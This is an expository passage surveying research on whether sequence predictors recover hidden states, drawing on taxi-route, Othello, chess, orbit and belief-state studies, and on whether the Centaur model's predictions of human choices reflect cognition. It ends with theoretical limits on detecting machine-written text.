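For the last column, the researchers replaced about one turn in ten with a random legal turn, always leaving a way to reach the destination. Even when they replaced only 1% of turns, the shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. Its training routes averaged about 40 turns, so roughly a third of routes that long would include a detour. A single detour therefore seems to have been enough to make most of the affected routes invalid.

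The researchers also drew the map that each model's routes implied. Even the random-walk model's map had streets running in impossible directions and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. When they added random errors to true routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so the model's errors were more than occasional slips.

For two of the models, training on shortest paths did little to reward learning the whole map. A perfect predictor of shortest paths would give most legal turns a probability near zero, so it would also have low distinction recall. Detours would give it histories that its source never produces. Random walks are a fairer test because they can include any legal turn. The model trained on them distinguished different states almost perfectly, and it still completed 74% of its routes when the testers changed three turns in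 four. But half the time it treated two routes to the same place differently. This fault disappeared when the testers looked only one turn ahead, and the compression score was then 100%. So the model was close to a statistical match, as defined in the first section, without fully recovering the state.

### Boards inside game-playing models

Some models pass these tests. Vafa and colleagues tested two transformers that Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. The model trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall. When Vafa and colleagues replaced half of its moves with random legal ones, 99% of its games remained legal throughout. The model trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 on the same measures, and only 5% of its games stayed legal when they replaced one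 move in ten. Strong players avoid most legal moves, so their games contain little evidence that those moves are legal.

Li's group and others also decoded the board from the Othello networks' activations. When they edited the activations, the predicted moves changed, and they argued from this that the networks use the decoded board. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) note in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* that a later analysis found the networks' representation of the game to be fragmented.

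Balogh and Jelasity studied chess. They trained 24 transformers of 86 million parameters each, using four training methods on six collections of games, which ranged from 500,000 random games to 16 million games between people. On new games, the models trained on the most data made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. Each model then played 1,000 games against several opponents, starting from the opening moves of games in its training data. The opponents made only legal moves, and they succeeded if the model made an illegal one. These are the results for a model trained by ordinary next-token prediction on ten million random games.

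| How the opponent chooses its moves | Games with an illegal move by the model |
|---|---|
| The model plays both sides, with the opponent's illegal moves corrected | 17% |
| The legal move to which the model gives the lowest probability | 52% |
| The legal move that most misleads a decoder of the board | 54% |
| A random legal move | 67% |
| The legal move after which the model gives some illegal reply the highest probability | 97% |

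The 17% is about what a small, steady error rate would produce. A player that moves legally 99.75% of the time has a 16% chance of making at least one illegal move in 70. The last opponent looks one move ahead for positions where the model is likely to fail, which requires access to the model's probabilities. It succeeds 97% of the time, so such positions can be reached in almost every game, even though ordinary play rarely leads to them.

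Models trained on games between people seemed more reliable. The strongest opponent succeeded in just under 40% of games against the next-token model trained on 16 million of these games, but in 86% when play began with 60 random moves. The model had apparently learned how people play in familiar positions better than it had learned the rules.

Balogh and Jelasity also trained decoders to read the board from each network's final layer. If a network used that board to choose its moves, an opponent who misled the decoder should have caused many illegal moves. For the model in the table, this opponent caused illegal moves less often than one who moved at random. When it did cause one, the move was legal on the decoded board only 14% of the time. Training the network to represent the board while it learned to predict moves hardly helped, since the strongest opponent still caused an illegal move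 in 98% of games. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models the decoded board has no causal role in the prediction.

These decoders read only the final layer. A network could use a board in its earlier layers but not in the last one, so the chess results don't refute the Othello experiments. The chess results do show that a decoder can find an accurate board in a network that makes its moves in some other way.

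### Predicting orbits

In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those orbits with a law of gravity that also applies to many other things. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that predicts orbits also learns something like Newton's law.

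The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, which means they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. The forces it predicted at the other points were badly wrong.

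On a larger set of solar systems, they used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to

$$\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where the m's are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For five samples of the network's forces, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and didn't depend on distance at all. When the researchers replaced the network with a simple method that had access to the true positions, velocities and masses, the program found Newton's law every time.

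Predicting these orbits may not require everything in Newton's law. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but the simulated planets are so light that their masses have no effect on their paths. To address this, Vafa and colleagues gave the network two of the true forces from each test system, so that only the effect of distance was left to work out. In a separate experiment, they used pairs of bodies with similar masses. The formula was still wrong, with a force that shrank exponentially with distance.

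Their test measures how readily a network learns a new task that depends on the state, which is more demanding than predicting from the state. They found the same weakness in Othello. When they trained a model to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong but produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the true one. This resembles the two Connect-4 boards with 990 and 980 discs in one column, which no test of the next move can tell apart.

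Still, a transformer trained first on Othello games learned to identify which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch. So the first network had learned a good deal about the board, though not in a form that carried over reliably to every new task.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three leading language models of 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five simulated orbits, a model received 450 positions and ten force values, and had to predict the remaining force values. Most results were poor, even though these models' training text includes plenty of physics. But the prompt didn't say that the values were forces, so the models had to infer that Newton's law applied before they could use it.

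### Why the best predictors keep track of hidden states

*Computational mechanics*, a theory of what predicting a process requires, also gives a mathematical reason to expect good predictors to recover states. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) applied the theory to language models in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*.

One of their examples is a source that repeats a pattern of three symbols: a 0, a 1 and the result of a coin toss, which is also 0 or 1. An observer who starts reading in the middle doesn't know which part of the pattern comes next. The probabilities the observer gives the three possibilities are called a *belief state*. They start at one third each, and the observer updates them by Bayes' rule after each symbol.

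Suppose the observer has seen 0 and then 1. The next symbol must be the coin toss, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. If the observer has instead seen 1 and then 0, the next symbol is either the pattern's fixed 0 or its fixed 1, again with equal probability. The best prediction is the same in both cases, but the belief states are different. If the next symbol is 0, the observer can be certain that the symbol after it will be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

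A predictor that stored only its current prediction would confuse the two cases and get the later symbol wrong half the time. According to Shai and colleagues, a theorem from 2001 implies that if a recurrent network predicts each next token as well as possible, its memory must contain everything about the past that helps predict any of the future. Transformers can reread earlier tokens, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Shai and colleagues offer the corresponding claim about transformers as a hypothesis.

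They tested it on two small sources. The first has three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, and together the points form a fractal. They trained a transformer on this source's output and fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64 activations at each token to the correct belief state. The map reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled the belief states among the histories before fitting the map, it no longer did.

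The second source, like the three-coin example in the first section, produces two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two agree. An observer of this source can have 36 different belief states, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next bit. The network still represented them differently. The distances between its internal representations matched those between belief states (R² of 0.95) much better than those between next-bit predictions (0.31). The final layer did not represent the belief states well, and the researchers found them only by combining the activations of all the layers. This is another reason for caution about the chess decoders.

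The theorem assumes the best possible prediction, and a bounded predictor may fall far short of that. On the output of a pseudorandom generator, for example, it can only give even odds, so it has nothing to keep track of. Even for sources without cryptography, Shai and colleagues note that a full belief state for a board game or a natural language would need more numbers than a network has activations at each token. The network could hold only a compressed version of that state.

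### Belief states in language models

In September 2026 Balcells, Lee and colleagues published *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, which looks for belief states in general-purpose language models. They tested six models with downloadable weights, including Qwen3.5-9B and two versions of Gemma 4, all released in 2026. They used 40 random processes with hidden states. They designed 30 of these for the study, so those 30 are unlikely to have been in the models' training data. Each prompt was 20,000 letters from one process, and the model had to learn the pattern from the prompt alone.

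The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, a linear decoder could read the correct belief state from the activations, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and the process. Decoders trained on shuffled or random belief states failed. When Balcells and colleagues changed the activations that carried the belief state so that they encoded an unrelated one, the predictions became much worse, which suggests that the models were using this information.

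However, the predictions were less accurate than the decoded beliefs would allow. For each of the four types of process, Qwen3.5-9B was typically about as accurate as a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. A decoder trained to predict the next letter directly from the activations usually did better than the model's own output. So these models seem to contain information about the state but use only part of it.

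Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could predict almost optimally, so their results are evidence about what accompanies good prediction, which is the question here, but not about how often models predict so well. They tested six models, the largest with nine billion parameters, on random strings of letters, which are very different from conversation.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used data closer to ordinary language. Jerpelea had a language model write about 100 million tokens of text while nudging its activations in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. Every 20 tokens on average, the direction switched to one of its two neighbours. The text looked fairly normal, but Jerpelea knew the true value of the hidden state (the current direction) at every token.

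Jerpelea trained a small transformer on this text from scratch. A decoder reading its activations identified the current direction 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. An ideal observer that had the writing model and the rules for changing direction was right 76% of the time. Most of the transformer's success came from recognising the eight styles of text. A second transformer, trained on text whose direction could jump anywhere on the ring, reached 52% on the same documents. Jerpelea takes the six-point difference as evidence that the first transformer had also learned how the hidden state moves. The two transformers did equally well on the part of each document before the first change of direction, where that knowledge doesn't help.

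The evidence is weaker for ordinary, unaltered text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched the activations of Gemma-2-9B and found 13 groups of features with the geometry expected of belief states. Five of them passed at least one test of whether the geometry helped to predict the text, while none of the artificial comparison groups did. The paper calls this evidence preliminary. Nobody knows the true hidden states behind ordinary text, so decoded beliefs cannot be checked against them. Studies of how well models capture human choices have the same problem.

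### What a capable agent must contain

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem about systems that act. If an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps, anyone who can observe its choices can work out from them how its environment behaves.

The method is to give the agent either-or goals and watch which option it pursues. Suppose an agent can push a door that opens with unknown probability P. We ask it to push the door 50 times and aim for either at most 20 openings or more than 20. The agent has to commit to one option with its first action. A good agent chooses the more likely option, so by varying the number 20 we can find where its choice changes, which is close to 50P.

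Let n be the largest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle. Let δ be its failure rate, so that its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate of P is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With n = 51 and δ = 0.2, an estimate of a probability of 0.5 is off by at most 0.11. The bound is less useful for rare events. If the true probability is 0.001, the error can be as large as 0.007, seven times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be competent in this sense and still badly misjudge how likely rare events are.

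The theorem makes strong assumptions. The environment must have a finite number of states and rules that never change, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other and observe the current state in full. The Connect-4 and taxi models, by contrast, are never given the state and have to infer it from the history. The theorem recovers the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and it gives no reason to expect an agent to track a state it can't observe. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of the state, but the extension needs a narrower set of goals.

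A second theorem by Richens and colleagues shows why long goals are necessary. If an agent only has to bring about results with its next action, its choices can be perfect and still reveal nothing about the probabilities. Predicting text differs because a predictor gives probabilities directly and needs no goals. The Manhattan models did have a goal, to reach a destination, but most of them failed when forced to take a few detours, so they were not competent enough for the theorem to apply.

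Requiring an agent to be competent at every goal in the set is like letting a judge ask any question. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) objects that the requirement is unrealistic for general agents, which do well on some tasks and fail on others. A gap in such an agent's knowledge may stay hidden until a long plan depends on one rare step. The study therefore certifies only the parts of a world model that a particular goal requires.

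Richens and colleagues partly anticipated this with an experiment. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, all of their trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. The method still recovered the probabilities fairly accurately, and the average error shrank at about the rate the theorem gives as the agents learned to handle longer goals. But Richens and colleagues stress that the theorem proves only that the agent's choices encode a world model. It doesn't show that the agent uses one to plan, so it is no evidence of a mechanism match.

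### Training a model to keep track

If next-token prediction doesn't guarantee state recovery, developers can train for it more directly. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) do this in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. Ordinary transformers can look up any earlier token, so they don't have to summarise the past. The paper adds a second training task, in which a small extra network is given the transformer's final activations at one token, along with the next token, and has to predict the final activations at that next token.

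They prove that if both tasks succeed perfectly, the activations form a belief state, because one could then generate the whole future from the activations alone by repeatedly predicting a token and updating the activations. Like the theorem for recurrent networks, the proof covers only perfect success.

Teoh and colleagues tested the method on the Manhattan random walks, training every model for six passes through the data instead of the one used in the 2024 study. With ordinary next-token training, the compression score rose from 0.50 to 0.65, and the share of valid routes with detours at 75% of turns rose from 74% to 85%. Part of the earlier failure may therefore have come from too little training. The new method raised these figures further, to 0.71 and 95%. Its map of Manhattan still had a few errors, most of them local.

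The method helped only slightly with ordinary language. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, its best version raised average accuracy on standard tests from 58.8% to 59.2% and made next-token prediction slightly worse. Teoh and colleagues compared four training methods on the taxi routes. All four produced models whose next turn was legal 100% of the time, but the compression scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.71.

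## Does accurate prediction of people's choices show a model of how people think?

In a psychology experiment, unlike in ordinary text, the researcher knows what each participant saw, which answers were possible and what followed each choice. Nobody can observe what the participant was thinking, but psychologists have competing theories about it, and we can compare a predictor with those theories.

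In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a language model of the same name to predict people's choices in 160 experiments, and it did so better than almost all the specialised theories. They called it "the first real candidate for a unified model of human cognition". Critics replied that it predicts behaviour and has nothing to do with cognition.

### How Centaur learned to predict participants

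Binz and colleagues collected about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in a data set called Psych-101. In many experiments, people chose repeatedly between options with unknown payouts. Other experiments tested memory or how people learn categories. The researchers wrote out each participant's session as text, starting with the instructions. A sentence or two for each trial then gave the key the participant pressed and the points they won.

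They then trained Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, on these texts. They kept its original weights fixed, added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number, and trained only the new ones. They computed the log loss only on the participants' responses, so the model was not trained to predict the instructions.

To score the predictions, they used a measure that is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction:

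$$1-\frac{\text{log loss of the model}}{\text{log loss of random guessing}}$$

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| A familiar task with a new cover story | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| A two-option task with a third option added | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 0.18 | 0.05 | none available |

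If every experiment had two options, the scores in the first row would mean that the models typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of 71%, 64% and 62%. Among the experiments that had a specialised model, Centaur beat that model in all but one.

That comparison somewhat disadvantages the specialised models. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists usually fit such a model to some of a person's choices and test it on the same person's other choices. Here, both the specialised models and Centaur had to predict people whose choices they had not been fitted to, but Centaur could adjust to each person by reading their earlier choices in the prompt.

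The results impressed some outside researchers, including the cognitive scientist Russ Poldrack, who told The New York Times in *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All* that no earlier model could do all these types of tasks "just like a human subject". By then the claim had become more modest. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), the version published in Nature, describes a model that predicts behaviour in many settings as "a first step" towards a unified theory. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) say in *Not Even Wrong* that the Nature paper uses the phrase "unified model of cognition" only in its conclusion, and not as a strong claim.

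The scores are good evidence of a statistical match, at least compared with the alternatives. Other tests are needed to show whether Centaur keeps track of what participants have learned, or works out their choices in anything like the way they do.

### Predicting choices without being told the task

People's choices follow patterns that have little to do with the task. Many people tend to repeat their last answer, for example, and others to alternate. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's advantage came from such patterns. Centaur beat specialised models even when the prompt described no task at all. In other tasks, it did poorly once they removed the participant's earlier choices.

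In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) changed the prompts in three ways for the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. In one task, participants learn which trees grow well in two gardens, and the transcript lists each tree's leafiness and branchiness and the points won.

| Change to the prompt | Tasks (of four) on which Centaur still beat the specialised model |
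|---|---|
| No instructions | 4 |
| Instructions replaced by an order to answer J every time | 4 |
| Everything removed except the participant's choices | 2 |

Centaur always predicted best with the original prompt, so it makes some use of the rest of the prompt. But Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial cues and doesn't truly understand the instructions.

The order to answer J is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Liu and Ding reason that a model that understood the order would always predict J. But Centaur's task is to predict a participant, and the transcript shows that participant pressing other keys, so a good predictor should predict that they will keep ignoring the order. Removing the instructions isn't decisive either, because a few dozen trials about trees and points are enough to work out roughly what the task is.

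The test that gave Centaur only the participants' choices is harder to dismiss, because Centaur had no information about the trees and so couldn't track what participants had learned about them. It still predicted choices better on two tasks than models designed around that learning. A predictor can therefore match people's choices more closely than a psychological theory does without recovering their mental states at all.

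### What the predictions depend on

Liu and Ding tested only four tasks, and they chose the ones where Centaur did best. Oh and Gobet (2026) ran a broader test in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained fourteen models, ranging from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101 and removed information from the prompts step by step. Their main results come from eight of these models and 27 experiments.

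They measured how much of a model's success survived each step, which they call *information retention*:

$$R=\frac{\ln k-L_{\text{reduced}}}{\ln k-L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here k is the number of options, ln k is the log loss of random guessing, and the two L's are the model's log loss with the reduced prompt and with the original one. Suppose there are two options, so random guessing has a log loss of 0.693 nats. If the model's loss is 0.443 with the original prompt, it is 0.25 below guessing. If the loss rises to 0.483 without the instructions, it is 0.21 below guessing, and R is 0.21/0.25, or 0.84. R is 1 if the loss is the same with both prompts, and 0 if the model does no better than guessing with the reduced one.

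| What the prompt contains | Average retention |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| The wording of each trial, with the details masked | −0.12 |
| Only the choices and a minimal statement of the options | −0.26 |

The masked prompts replaced numbers with phrases like "some points" and the description of the object with "a shape". This step alone accounted for about three quarters of the total information lost. So on average, the models depend mainly on what the participant saw and what happened after each choice.

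These results fit the earlier ones better than they first seem to. Removing the instructions reduces accuracy only slightly, as Liu and Ding had found. Two of the tasks that Xie and Zhu examined are among the 27, and in those the choices alone do predict well, though in most experiments they don't.

In the example above, a retention of −0.12 would mean a loss of 0.723, which is worse than a coin toss. A predictor that only lacked information could avoid this by giving even odds. The models must therefore have made confident mistakes, probably because the masked prompts were unlike anything in their training. So the experiment shows that these models need the details, but it doesn't measure how much the choices alone could reveal, which would require training a model only on the choices.

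Oh and Gobet also shuffled the earlier trials. In one experiment, participants see three objects and pick the odd one out. Each set of objects is chosen independently and participants get no feedback, so the order of earlier sets shouldn't matter, and shuffling them hardly changed the trained models' predictions. Shuffling did change the predictions in another experiment, where participants choose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, and each offer depends on the previous answer.

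Like the compression test in the last section, this test checks whether a model treats equivalent histories alike. The result is encouraging, but a model that ignored all earlier trials would also pass the odd-one-out test. The payment experiment rules out that explanation only for payments. Psych-101 also contained only one experiment in which the order of trials clearly didn't matter.

### When the model makes the choices itself

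In the tests so far, Centaur predicted a real person's choices one at a time and was then shown what the person actually did. Namazova and colleagues asked what happens when Centaur makes all the choices itself, as it must if researchers use it as a simulated participant.

One of their tasks has two options and 100 trials. For the first 50 trials, option 1 pays out 80% of the time and option 2 pays out 20%. Then the odds swap without warning. People notice after several trials and change to option 2.

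A model can predict a learner's choices very well without learning anything itself. Suppose someone picks option 1 up to trial 55 and option 2 from then on. A model that gives a probability of 98/99 to repeating the last choice will correctly predict every choice but one after the first trial, with an average log loss under 0.06 nats. But the model's choices don't depend on the payouts, so if it makes the choices itself, starting with option 1, it has only about a 10% chance of switching in the ten trials after the payouts swap.

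Centaur is much more sophisticated, but it had a similar weakness. On sessions generated by a simple learning program, it predicted the program's choices better than Llama did. But when the two models made their own choices, Llama changed options after the swap much as the program had. Centaur's response was weaker and varied a lot between runs, and in some runs it never switched away from option 1.

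A likely reason is that the person has already done the learning. Their recent choices show which option they believe is better, so a predictor can copy that belief instead of working it out from the payouts. When the predictor has to generate choices on its own, it has no human choices to copy. A judge would miss this fault if shown a real history and one further choice, but could catch it if shown the whole session.

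The *horizon task* gave similar results. Participants get either one free choice or six, and those with six explore more because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as the specialised model did, but it didn't explore more with six choices when it made its own. On a card-sorting test that was not in Centaur's training data, the specialised model was better at both predicting and imitating people.

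Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur's own choices were human-like in three experiments, including the horizon task. They compared the distributions of total reward and of a parameter for how strongly people seek information. Namazova and colleagues tested whether the number of remaining choices changed behaviour, which is what the horizon task was designed to measure. A model can match people on those distributions without reproducing this effect.

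Unusual tasks reveal larger differences between Centaur and people. O'Grady (2025) reported in Science that critics found Centaur recalls far too many digits and responds with superhuman reaction times. Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that this is to be expected, because nothing in the model imposes the basic limits of the human mind. A transformer can look up any digit in its prompt, however long the list. Its output matches people's only where the training data show the effects of limited human memory.

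### Familiar experiments and new ones

Centaur's size matters little for predicting new participants in familiar experiments. Orr and colleagues wondered in their 2025 critique whether a model with 500 million or 1.5 billion parameters might do as well. Oh and Gobet found that models with 0.6 to 1 billion parameters matched a 70-billion-parameter copy of Centaur that they had trained, if the small models had enough added adjustable weights.

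Eight models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, trained with the same set-up, had log losses between 0.509 and 0.537. The copy of Centaur, at 0.524, was in the middle of that range. Training on Psych-101 lowered the loss by 0.19 on average, while going from the smallest to the largest model in a family lowered it by only about 0.02.

On 18 new experiments from outside Psych-101, the same eight models had losses between 0.788 and 1.033, and the larger models did clearly better. Oh and Gobet also compared all fourteen models with an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model not trained on Psych-101. All fourteen beat it on the familiar experiments, but only three did on the new ones.

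The small models seem to have learned how people behave in the 160 training experiments rather than general principles of human choice. General principles should have helped more with the next 18 experiments. The larger models transfer better, but they had much of that advantage before training on any of the choices, presumably because they had already been trained on an enormous amount of ordinary text.

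Psych-101 can't show whether a model captures an individual person, because it never tracks the same person from one experiment to another. A model could predict each session well without representing that a cautious gambler might also be a cautious investor.

### Behaviour without cognition

No improvement in Centaur's predictions would satisfy some of its critics. Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur is on a path to a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition". They think a theory of cognition has to specify which mechanisms produce the behaviour. They contrast Centaur with *cognitive architectures* such as ACT-R and Soar, programs in which researchers have built explicit mechanisms for memory, learning and action.

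Those mechanisms limit what a theory can predict. No serious theory allows memories that become easier to recall as time passes, or people who remember long lists better than short ones. Orr and colleagues, adapting a phrase of the physicist Wolfgang Pauli, say that Centaur "isn't even wrong". They think its method would fit data with these patterns just as easily as real data, since it can learn almost any statistical regularity. Centaur's success is therefore weak evidence about how people think, because it would probably have succeeded even if people's minds worked quite differently.

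Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) took their argument further in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality*, which imagines a demon that can describe exactly what any agent is doing in any experiment. The demon compares all 12,720 pairs of Centaur's experiments and finds no difference in what Centaur does, which is always to read the beginning of a story about someone in an experiment and continue it. Only the stories vary, so Centaur can't be credited with being good at many different tasks.

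This seems right about the task but not about what happens inside the model. At a similar level of description, a computer fetches an instruction, carries it out and moves on to the next, whether it is playing chess or calculating taxes. Continuing a story about gambling could still involve quite different steps from continuing one about memory, and someone would have to examine the network to find out.

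Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tried to compare mechanisms explicitly. They warn against the *ascription fallacy*, which is explaining a machine's behaviour with a theory of human behaviour because the machine behaves like a person. Their test case was the *two-step task*. A player chooses one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet, and then chooses an alien there who may have treasure.

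They used research on human learning to derive four features that a realistic model of this task should have. The model should update its estimates after each reward, evaluate a spaceship by combining the chance of reaching each planet with the planet's value, keep the first choice in memory until the outcome is known, and have a limited memory. They judged that Centaur has only one of these features, the memory of the first choice. On their scale from 0 to 1, Centaur scored 0.96 for matching human performance and 0.17 for structure.

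The limited memory is clearly missing. The conclusions about learning and planning are less certain, because Da Pelo and colleagues inferred them from the network's design. They note, for instance, that Centaur's weights don't change during a session. But as the last section described, language models can update estimates of a hidden state in their activations while their weights stay fixed. We don't know whether Centaur keeps such estimates of the planets' value, but a decoder could help us find out.

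They also tried to reproduce Centaur's accuracy with five general-purpose models that were not trained on Psych-101 but could look up information about the task's rewards. These models had log losses of 0.54 to 0.58, compared with 0.51 for Centaur and 0.61 for the specialised model. When they retested two of the models without the reward information for the current trial, the log losses rose to 0.67 and 0.69, close to the 0.693 of a coin toss, so the good results depended heavily on that information. This is weak evidence that other systems can match Centaur, but the warning about the fallacy doesn't depend on it.

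Beyond choices, Binz and colleagues found that the uncertainty in Centaur's predictions tracked how long people took to respond, and that its activations predicted participants' brain activity better than Llama's did. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that people are slower when a choice is more uncertain, so any model with accurate choice probabilities would track response times too. Orr and colleagues similarly argue that the brain and the model must both represent what the task is about, so one can help to predict the other's activity even if they process that information differently.

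Both replies are sound. The findings are compatible with the predictor using the same mechanism as people, but we would also expect them from an accurate predictor that used a different one.

### Prediction as a ceiling for theories

Oh and Gobet defend models like Centaur against the charge that they only exploit shortcuts, but agree that the models are not theories of cognition. The models "commit to no mechanism" and don't explain how a choice comes about. Their generality depends on this, since a model with no assumptions about memory or learning can fit experiments on either.

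Oh and Gobet argue that such a model can estimate the *noise ceiling*, the best prediction anyone could achieve given that people's choices are partly random. In the terms of the first section, this is an estimate of the source's entropy. Suppose that in some experiment guessing gives a loss of 0.693 nats, a psychological theory gives 0.60, and a trained network gives 0.50. The theory then accounts for about half of what we know to be predictable. Without the network, a psychologist might have attributed the other half to chance.

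The estimate may understate how predictable people are, as a network's loss shows only that they are at least that predictable. Oh and Gobet's models reach similar losses on familiar experiments, but this doesn't prove that they have reached the limit of what can be predicted, since models trained on encrypted data would also agree on a loss far above the entropy. Oh and Gobet accept that the limit may come from the training method. The estimate also depends on what the prompt contains, because adding a participant's age or mood might make some of the apparent noise predictable. Oh and Gobet consider the estimate unvalidated for new experiments, where the models still differ widely.

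The Nature version of the Centaur paper shows how a ceiling can improve a theory. Participants chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had rated. From the data, the language model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. This rule scored 181.7 on a measure of misfit, where lower is better, compared with 72.5 for Centaur.

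The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In all of them, the participant had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. When Binz and colleagues replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture of the two strategies, the misfit fell to 71.7. The mixture is a short formula that psychologists can read and test, and it predicts as well as a network with 70 billion parameters.

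The two had nearly the same statistical fit but almost nothing else in common. The formula may not describe what people do either, but it is a definite hypothesis about how they combine the ratings, which further experiments could refute. Oh and Gobet describe a more automatic version of this approach by Rmus and colleagues (2025), in which a language model writes psychological theories as short programs. Some of these programs matched or beat both Centaur and the best theories written by people.

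### Simulated participants and survey respondents

A researcher who only wants to try out an experiment cheaply on simulated participants doesn't need a theory of how people think. Namazova and colleagues compare this use to the program AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold. A simulated participant could be just as useful without thinking like a person, as long as its behaviour matches people's.

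In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found that the training developers add after next-token prediction makes models match human behaviour less well. They found this across model families, sizes and training objectives. Most models that people use as chatbots have had this training. The finding agrees with the evidence in the third section, and it is why Oh and Gobet started from models without such training. But the effect may not hold for every measure, since the Llama model that changed options more convincingly than Centaur had been trained to follow instructions.

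Simulated people are well suited to surveys, because researchers often want only the percentage of people who give each answer. Kolluri and colleagues (2025), whose work Oh and Gobet summarise, trained a model called Socrates on large social science surveys that included respondents' demographic details. They found that the model predicted individuals' responses more accurately when trained on pairs of contrasting answers than when trained by imitation alone.

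The model that best matches a group's percentages may not be the one that best predicts individuals' answers. Suppose 60% of a group agree with a statement, and nothing in the data shows which people agree. A model that answers "agree" 60% of the time reproduces the group's percentages, but it matches a randomly chosen person's answer only 52% of the time. A model that always answers "agree" is right about 60% of individuals, but it wrongly predicts that everyone agrees.

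A model can predict the right percentages for every question and still be seriously wrong about how people's answers are related. If half the population supports one policy and the same half supports another, then 50% support both. A model that answers each question separately, with the right percentages, will report 25%. As with the three coin results in the first section, a judge can detect this only by seeing both of each respondent's answers.

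## How well can judges detect machine imitation of people?

As with simulated survey respondents, how well a judge can detect machine text depends on the information the judge has. In recent Turing tests, people mistook some language models for humans at least as often as they would have by guessing. Simple programs trained on labelled examples detected machine responses that people missed. A secret key can let a judge detect text that no efficient judge without the key can tell from a model's ordinary output.

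### The best possible detector

Most detectors score each text for how machine-like it seems and label it "machine" if the score is above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more machine texts but also mislabels more human ones. The *ROC curve* plots the share of machine texts caught against the share of human texts mislabeled, at every threshold. The area under this curve, or *AUROC*, is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

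Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on this area. If δ is the statistical distance between machine and human text, the share of machine texts caught can exceed the share of human texts accused by at most δ. The ROC curve therefore can't rise more than δ above the diagonal line that represents guessing. Working out the area under the highest curve allowed gives

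$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \frac12 + \delta - \frac{\delta^2}{2}$$

At a distance of 0.1, the AUROC can be at most 0.595, and an AUROC of 0.9 requires a distance of about 0.55. Accusing a student of cheating calls for a stricter standard. A detector needs a distance of at least 0.89 to catch 90% of machine-written essays while accusing only 1% of honest students.

Even the best detector may fall short of the limit. The yes-or-no predictor in the first section was at a distance of 0.1 from its source, but the best AUROC for a single answer is 0.55, because only one threshold is useful. A detector with limited computing power can do much worse. It can only guess whether a string came from a good pseudorandom generator or a truly random source, although the distance between the two is almost 1.

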